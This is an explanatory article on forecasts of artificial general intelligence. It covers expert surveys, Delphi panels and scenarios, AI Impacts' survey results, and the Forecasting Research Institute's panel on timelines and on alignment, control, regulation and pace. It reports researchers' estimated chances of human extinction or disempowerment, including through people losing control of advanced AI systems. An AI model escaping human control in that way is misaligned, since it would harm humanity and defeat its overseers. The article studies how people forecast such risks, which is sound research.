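# Foresight studies of artificial general intelligence: timelines, and how they weigh alignment, control and regulation

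## What the studies forecast and how they can compare safety measures with the pace of progress

Foresight studies of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use surveys, forecasting panels and written scenarios to explore when AI may match or exceed people across most cognitive work, and what may follow. Such studies date back at least to the early 1970s, when the researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how many years it would take machines to reach adult human intelligence, and how they rated the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), about half of those who answered the takeover question thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

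Recent studies still forecast both when AGI will arrive and what dangers it could bring. Many of the researchers also ask what would improve the outcome, and four options recur: aligning AI systems with human intentions, keeping people in control of them, regulating them, and changing the speed at which they improve. The conclusions we can draw about these options from a study depend on what its respondents took AGI to be and what kind of question the researchers asked them.

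### Definitions of AGI and their effect on dates

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for artificial general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. They range from systems that do most economically valuable work to systems that change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

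Three groups of researchers have collected forecasts of when AI will meet definitions of this kind. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts.

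| Target | Threshold | Who answered | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Müller and Bostrom | Machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 170 respondents, 2012–13 | 2040 |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
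| Full automation of labor, Grace and colleagues | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 774 AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

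The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, although they come from one survey and describe nearly the same event, since machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question on full automation came after respondents had thought about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing workers, although the question was only about feasibility.

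The other rows differ in more than their definitions. Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition than Grace and colleagues, but they also surveyed different people, a decade earlier. The institute's test leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to pass, but it also requires top-tenth performance, a cost below a set limit and a product on the market. The three-year gap between 2047 and 2050 therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

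Sarma and colleagues separate three events that a forecaster might have in mind: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it spreads into widely used products; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

### The most likely year, the median and the mean

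A timeline is best given as a probability distribution over years, but people who quote one usually reduce it to a single year, which they can do in at least three ways. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2030, 20% in 2035, 20% in 2040, 15% in 2050, 10% in 2070 and 10% in 2100.

- The most likely year, or mode, is 2030, because no other year has as much as 25%.
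- The median is 2040. The probabilities add up to 45% by 2035 and to 65% by 2040, so the halfway point falls there.
- The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is 2047.

If the last 10% moves from 2100 to 2200, the mean rises to 2057, while the mode and the median stay the same. Such distributions are skewed because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late. This forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2030, but the forecaster thinks it 75% likely that AGI will not have arrived by then.

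In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, and the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean about four decades past the median. About 4% answered "never", which has no year, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages.

The Forecasting Research Institute allowed for the possibility that AGI never arrives by asking separately whether it would arrive and when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the assumption that they would, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates this finding, because someone who held exactly those views would give AGI only a 40% chance by then (80% of 50%) and,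 if we interpolate between the published points, would reach even odds in the late 2050s.

A group's distribution can also be wide because each member is unsure or because confident members disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first paper from the institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts.

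### Kinds of study

A one-off survey shows what a group of people believed at one moment, so its results depend on who was asked. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and heard from 170. The respondents came from a conference on the philosophy of AI, conferences on AGI, a Greek association of AI researchers and a list of the hundred most-cited authors in the field. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment (2017)* later criticised this mix because only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences.

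The mix of respondents affected the answers about danger more than those about dates. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among the AGI conference-goers and 2050 among the most-cited authors. The conference-goers put the probability that HLMI would lead to existential catastrophe in the long run at 24%, and the most-cited authors put it at 8%. Across all respondents, the average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To find out whether refusals had distorted the result, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers, too few to tell. They described their aim as gauging perceptions, which is what a survey of this kind can do.

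Surveying more people does not make forecasts less sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead when they asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability, but 34 years ahead when they asked for its probability by a given year. When forecasts differ between two separate surveys, the results also cannot show whether people changed their minds or different people answered.

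**Repeated panels.** Researchers can separate those two explanations by asking the same people the same question again. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked panelists how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among those who answered both times, nine months apart, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast. Much of the rise in the average therefore came from a minority who moved further. However, a panel can't show that its members are right until enough of their forecasts have come due.

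**Delphi studies.** A Delphi study adds argument to the survey. Researchers at RAND developed the method because, in a meeting of experts, the loudest voice may beat the soundest argument, and people are reluctant to drop an opinion they have stated in front of their peers. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, illustrates the procedure with a forecast of the first crewed landing on Mars:

1. Each expert gives a date, anonymously.
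2. The organisers show everyone the range and ask those at its extremes to reconsider or to give their reasons.
3. The organisers summarise the reasons, and the whole panel answers again and may rebut them.
4. The panel sees the rebuttals and the new group result, and makes a final estimate.

Gordon advises organisers to report the median, because one extreme answer can distort the mean, and to show the spread of answers alongside it. He says panels usually have 15 to 35 people and stresses that their results do not predict the views of experts in general or of another panel.

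Researchers dispute whether the rounds improve accuracy. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in most cases opinions converged markedly from round to round. Convergence is useful only if the arguments cause it, and Gordon cites a critic, Fred Woudenberg, who found that it results from pressure on those with extreme opinions. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND itself, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Gordon concedes that a Delphi is probably no more accurate than any other expert judgement, but he values it for the reasons experts give, including their reasons for disagreeing. But according to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting (2001)*, organisers often ask for a single figure, such as the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and skip the written justifications.

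Two variants of the Delphi method matter for AGI. One is the real-time Delphi, which has no rounds. Participants fill in an online questionnaire, see the group's current answers and reasons, and may return to revise their own as often as they like. The Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, uses this form. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, found that it produced information as rich as the conventional method's in much less time. The drawback is that early participants see only a handful of answers while late ones see nearly all of them, and anyone who doesn't return never reconsiders their answers in light of later ones.

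The policy Delphi, by contrast, is meant to set out the disagreements over a policy question, not to produce a probability. Its inventor, Murray Turoff, held that a policy question has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". In his chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), he tells organisers to look for the strongest opposing views instead of a consensus. Participants rate the desirability and feasibility of each option, the importance of the issues, and their confidence in the supporting claims. The ratings can show that participants consider an option, such as a global treaty on AI, desirable but unworkable.

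A scenario set combines a few uncertainties to describe several possible futures. For example, combining fast or slow progress with strong or weak regulation gives four futures. Planners can then check whether a policy would work in all of them. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. A scenario set doesn't show which future is more likely unless it includes probabilities. The choice of uncertainties also determines which factors can appear to matter. If regulation is the same in every future, it cannot explain why one ends better than another.

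A single narrative scenario follows one path in detail. It has to state how each event leads to the next, so critics can challenge a particular step. This detail also makes the whole story improbable. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten occur is about 11%.

### Why the four factors do not compete on one scale

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals and values their developers or users intend. Control is people's continuing ability to oversee, limit, correct or shut down AI systems. A company might contain a badly aligned system through monitoring and restricted access, while a well-aligned one might run in so many places that nobody could switch it off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* reflects this difference by listing assessing loss-of-control risk under risk assessment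 and specifying a system's purpose under the development of trustworthy systems.

Regulation means binding rules and their enforcement, so a developer's voluntary promise to test its models does not count. The pace of progress is how fast capabilities grow, which is distinct from the date AGI arrives. For example, two forecasters may both expect AGI in 2040, while one expects steady growth and the other expects a long stall followed by a surge.

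These factors differ in kind. Alignment is a property of a system, control is a relation between people and systems, regulation is an instrument of government, and pace is a rate. They also act through one another. If a licensing law delays a powerful model by two years, and researchers use that time to find and repair a dangerous flaw in its goals, the repair depended on the law, the delay and the research. Since each was necessary, any division of the credit into percentages is arbitrary.

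These links may not always hold. Slower progress gives alignment researchers more time, but it helps them less if their experiments need the newest models. A national law may slow developers in one country but not their rivals elsewhere. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which speed of progress would make them most optimistic, and avoided this second complication by telling them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

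### Four ways to weigh them

Researchers can ask how much priority each factor deserves. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to how much it does now, and most respondents wanted more. Such answers depend on how neglected the research seems as well as how much good it would do. Most respondents also called alignment an important and hard problem, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

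Experts can also rate measures for effectiveness. In Gordon's model question, panelists score ways to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons from 1 to 10 for effectiveness and practicality. Such scores rank the measures but don't estimate how much risk each one removes. If a panel gave licensing an 8 and alignment research a 4, that would not mean licensing removes twice as much risk. And if licensing works by requiring companies to do alignment research, the two scores count some of the same benefit twice.

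Scenario writers weigh the factors by choosing which event decides the outcome. If disaster follows when a company ignores a warning, and safety follows when it stops to investigate, the writer has treated a choice about pace as decisive. Another writer could start from the same facts and have a regulator or a better alignment technique prevent the disaster. The deciding event shows where a writer thinks the outcome can be changed, but not how much the odds would change.

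To estimate how much safety measures would reduce a risk, researchers have to ask for the risk under two different assumptions and compare the answers. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for this reason: an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a Delphi study of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, allows such a comparison. One set of forecasts assumed business as usual, which, as *Unmitigated? (2026)* explains, meant that organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI. The other assumed "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths, in 18 of 24 areas of risk. With the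 pragmatic efforts, five areas stayed above 10%. The comparison shows the forecast effect of the whole package of measures, but not how much regulation or alignment contributed.

Even when two forecasts differ in only one assumed factor, that factor may not be the cause of the difference in risk. For example, suppose AI has an even chance of being dangerous or mild by nature. Without regulation, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI is dangerous and 2% if it is mild, and regulation halves the risk in both cases. Governments respond to the danger they see, so they regulate in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the mild ones. A forecaster who knows all these figures will put the risk at 8.2% in worlds with regulation and 5.6% in worlds without it. Regulation looks harmful, even though it halves the risk wherever governments adopt it, because most of the worlds with regulation are dangerous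 ones. Forecasts that assume slow or fast progress can be distorted in the same way, since whatever slows AI down, such as a technical obstacle, a war or a frightening accident, may also change the risk in other ways. Researchers can reduce the problem by specifying the cause, for instance by asking forecasters to suppose that a law passed or failed by a single vote for reasons unrelated to AI.

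## The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people and what would follow. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. AI Impacts had put nearly the same questions to smaller groups in 2016 and 2022, and it repeated them in December 2024. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, so the published timelines reflect what researchers believed two years earlier, in the first year after the launch of ChatGPT.

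### Who answered

AI Impacts invited every author it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, or in one leading journal. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part.

Such a low response rate would distort the results if worried researchers replied more readily than others. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid people to take part, to attract those without a strong interest in the subject too. And 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few can have quit at the questions on human extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.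 They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI, yet their median probability of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

The sample was still skewed, with women replying at about two-thirds of the average rate. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so a balanced sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates. A bigger omission may be the staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the six venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts gave this warning about its 2024 round.

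### How 1,714 answers became one year

Each respondent saw only a random part of the questionnaire. For the questions about dates, half the respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

Each respondent supplied three points on a curve of rising probability over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of skewed distribution, to each person's points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. For HLMI, it was 2047, based on 1,714 people's answers.

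An average of this kind can hide disagreement. Suppose one researcher is certain HLMI will arrive in 2035 and another is certain it will arrive in 2100. For every year between those dates, their average probability that HLMI has arrived is 50%, although the first researcher's is 100% and the second's is 0%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data to see how much the method of analysis affects the results. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points, and in the worst cases the fit takes almost no account of one of them. But a more flexible curve barely changed the combined result. The choice between the mean and the median of the probabilities had a large effect. Adamczewski used the median, but had very little confidence that it was the better choice.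 He could not average the years themselves because a few respondents had given enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

### The dates from 2016 to 2024

| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
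| Respondents who wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies in that round, from about 10% of those it contacted, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. It published the results only in September 2026, so they too describe earlier opinion.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years closer. It is more likely that a year of rapid progress changed researchers' minds than that the shift came from a change in who was surveyed. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two venues to six, but 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two, and they answered much like the rest.

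Sarma and colleagues mention an old suspicion, based on limited data, that people predict AGI is about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The AI Impacts series does not fit that pattern well. Its respondents expected HLMI in 45 years when asked in 2016, but in 18 years when asked in 2024.

A median date also doesn't show how likely respondents thought an early arrival was. Their combined forecast in 2023 put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%, so its arrival then would not have contradicted them. Their forecast of the order of events was easier to contradict. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but in Information Age, the OpenAI researcher Shantanu Jain could list frontier mathematics among AI's achievements by 2026.

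### Why "every task" and "every occupation" got different dates

In 2023, respondents put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI, and in 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The raw medians that Adamczewski published for 2023 show that the gap does not come from the fitted curves or from mixing the two forms of the question:

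| Question | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labor (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents thought full automation was much further off, whichever form they saw. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions themselves, not from one question having gone to more sceptical people.

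Grace and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise partly because the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science. This explanation seems too weak, because it could account for the gap only if researchers expected disruptions to delay automation by many decades. Their suggestion that earlier questions influenced answers to the automation question seems more plausible. Respondents had just named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, so they had a hard case in mind. Someone who reads "every task" without that preparation may picture typical tasks and forget those hardest to automate. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question.

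It is less clear which date deserves more trust. Grace and colleagues also asked how far respondents' own areas of AI had come towards human level since they started working in them. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the HLMI answer. But that calculation covers individual areas of AI research, not occupations such as surgery or plumbing. Researchers were also deeply split on the question about occupations. Adamczewski found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster put the probability of full automation near zero and another near 100%.

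Adamczewski suggests combining the two questions if a single summary is needed. By his calculation, the median expert gave the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. No respondent answered that combined question, and he is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. He also found that journalists and commentators have reported the HLMI date of 2047 far more often than the later date from the other question, even though the two are inconsistent.

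### Safety research, alignment and pace

Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research broadly, as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered thought society should prioritize it more. Half of the respondents read an additional example about bias in AI systems, which did not affect the results.

To ask about alignment, Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. The survey did not ask for reasons. A researcher might hold all three views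 because he or she thinks useful work must wait for more advanced systems, or that other problems are also important and easier to solve.

On pace, respondents chose the speed of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

- 5% chose much slower progress and 30% somewhat slower.
- 27% chose the current speed.
- 23% chose somewhat faster progress and 16% much faster.

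In 2024, 34% wanted slower progress, 34% wanted faster and 29% wanted the current speed, according to Portfolio. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

Of the researchers surveyed, 70% want more safety research and 35% want AI development to slow down. Each figure counts the people who favour a change, however small or large, so the two don't show that researchers think safety research matters twice as much as slowing down. Someone who wants slightly more safety research and a drastic slowdown would count once in each figure. Respondents could also ask for more safety research without giving anything up, whereas the pace question made them choose between speeds, and faster AI has benefits that many of them want.

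The totals do not show how many researchers want both more safety research and slower progress. If 70% want the first and 35% want the second, the overlap could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. Grace and colleagues asked no comparable question about regulation, so their results cannot be used to rank it against the other measures. To get a ranking, they would have had to make respondents choose, for instance by asking whether safety research, enforcing rules or slowing development would reduce risk most if given a fixed sum or a year of political effort.

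O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, note that AI experts and the American public both wanted more regulation in a Pew Research Center poll. In mid-2024 they ran their own survey, which drew 4,260 usable responses and included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 4% of the answers concerned alignment and control, and another 4% concerned regulation, including fears of both too much and too little. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%. These shares don't show which remedies researchers prefer either, since someone who fears malicious use might want strict laws, better-controlled models or a slower release of new ones.

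Grace and colleagues also asked how fast technology would advance once HLMI existed. The argument for an intelligence explosion is that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up their own improvement, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that this argument is broadly correct, but only a 20% chance that the rate of progress would rise dramatically within two years of HLMI. Researchers who take the first answer seriously have a reason to care about the pace of progress around the time of HLMI, which a question about "the next five years" does not capture.

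### The probability of extremely bad outcomes

When asked to assume that HLMI will exist, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

Each person also answered one of three more direct questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. When the question named only future AI advances as the cause, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. The share was 51% when the question named people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and 41% when it set a limit of a hundred years.

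The second result should not exceed the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine, but a gap of four percentage points between groups of 1,321 and 661 people could also be chance. The medians, 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control, exaggerate the gap, because many people answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one to the next. The same caution applies to the rise between rounds. The median for the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%.

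O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for these probabilities at all. They argue that the questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, only 3% of the answers to an open question named existential risk as the main worry. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. In AI Impacts' reply, Grace criticises the rival survey for a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited.

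Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers work with numbers and may be less easily swayed by such examples. Still, it is safer to conclude that many of them do not dismiss the risk than to treat 5% as a measurement of it.

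### The Cybernews survey and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, nearly two years after the last AI Impacts round. It defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. This is a less demanding standard than HLMI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of the respondents said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Just over half also said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed this while also believing that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

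Among respondents, 39% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, 16% wanted a temporary pause and 25% wanted to keep the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, led with the 55% who wanted to slow or pause development. When Cybernews asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 38% chose misuse by people, 28% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20% chose misaligned systems. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. AI Impacts found a similar share with different wording.

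With about 100 answers, the 55% who wanted to slow or pause has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Misuse's lead over structural effects could be due to chance, but its lead over misalignment probably is not. These margins hold only for a random sample of researchers. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which is a looser rule than publication at six leading venues.

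How respondents are selected can affect a survey's results far more than how many there are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question to survey people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023.

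In 2026, 55% of Cybernews' respondents favoured a slowdown or pause, while 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred slower progress in 2024. Chance alone can't explain the difference, but Cybernews asked different people a different question, about what should happen to frontier systems, and offered a pause as an option. The timing was also unusual. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a public warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania. Researchers may well have become keener on slowing down since 2024, but this poll cannot show by how much.

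More than 1,250 people, including researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks, but that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They outnumber the Cybernews respondents twelve to one, but no percentage can be calculated from their signatures because nobody counted the colleagues who read the letter and declined to sign. The letter does record a public position taken by staff of the leading companies, the group that AI Impacts believes its surveys reach least well.

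## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its forecasts under slow and rapid progress

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The same people answer new questions about AI roughly once a month, and the most accurate forecasters win prizes. The institute plans to continue the panel through 2028. AI Impacts, by contrast, surveys a new sample of researchers in each round and pays them the same whether or not their forecasts come true.

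In the panel's ninth wave, the institute asked how likely a global catastrophe would be if AI progressed slowly and if it progressed rapidly. The answers are the clearest figures available on how much forecasters think the pace of progress matters, but they are easy to misread.

### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey:

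- 119 worked on AI policy, mostly at think tanks and research institutes.
- 76 were computer scientists, including highly cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers.
- 76 worked in the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.
- 68 were economists, most of them professors.

The institute gives the four groups equal weight in its combined results, so the policy experts do not dominate them. It also recruited 60 superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They earned that record on geopolitical questions, and it may not carry over to a technology with few precedents. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public who had taken part in its earlier research. They are probably more attentive than average, and the institute weights their answers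 to match the US population by age, income, education, party and other traits.

Most of the experts the institute approached did not join. Its full lists named 4,013 candidates in the four fields, and 280 of them, about 7%, completed a survey. Others joined through recommendations or because they were on *Time* magazine's lists of influential people in AI.

Murphy and colleagues compared the respondents with everyone they had invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. The researchers counted anyone who worked on AI safety or catastrophic risk as having such ties. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for both differences by giving more weight to members of underrepresented groups, which barely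 changed the results. But weighting cannot correct for any difference in views between the company employees who agreed to join and their colleagues who refused.

### How a wave works

Each wave has five or six questions. When the answer is a quantity, panelists estimate its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a 25th percentile of 9% and a 75th percentile of 28%. Panelists also explain their reasoning in writing. The median time they took on each of the first three surveys was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public.

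Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus any prizes for accuracy. The institute awards these prizes using a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score if they report what they believe. For example, suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A panelist who thinks an event has a 70% chance would expect an average penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

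This works well for questions about next year, but prizes for forecasts about 2100 can't be awarded soon. The institute therefore asks about both near and distant dates, hoping to learn whether people who are accurate in the short run hold distinctive views about the long run. Sarma and colleagues think repeated questioning may similarly identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. This requires experts to stay on the panel. The number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third.

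In the first three waves, the experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days each, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, which gives little support to the idea that economists are more sceptical than company employees.

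Different groups can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and that an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

### AGI dates and the expected impact of AI

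The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, within a cost limit. A footnote in its summary describes a stricter definition, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The results below use the 90th-percentile definition.

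Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so anyone who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than their own estimate of its arrival.

The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The gap is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

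Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in the first three waves, but in Wave 8 they expected more on a nearer-term question as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

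The institute also repeated a first-wave question about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a "Technological Richter Scale" devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium), and the rise of human beings at level 10.

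On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of these panelists raised their forecasts by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much. The chance that experts gave to level 9 or above rose only slightly, from 32% to 35%. Their views moved mostly towards the middle of the scale, and the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

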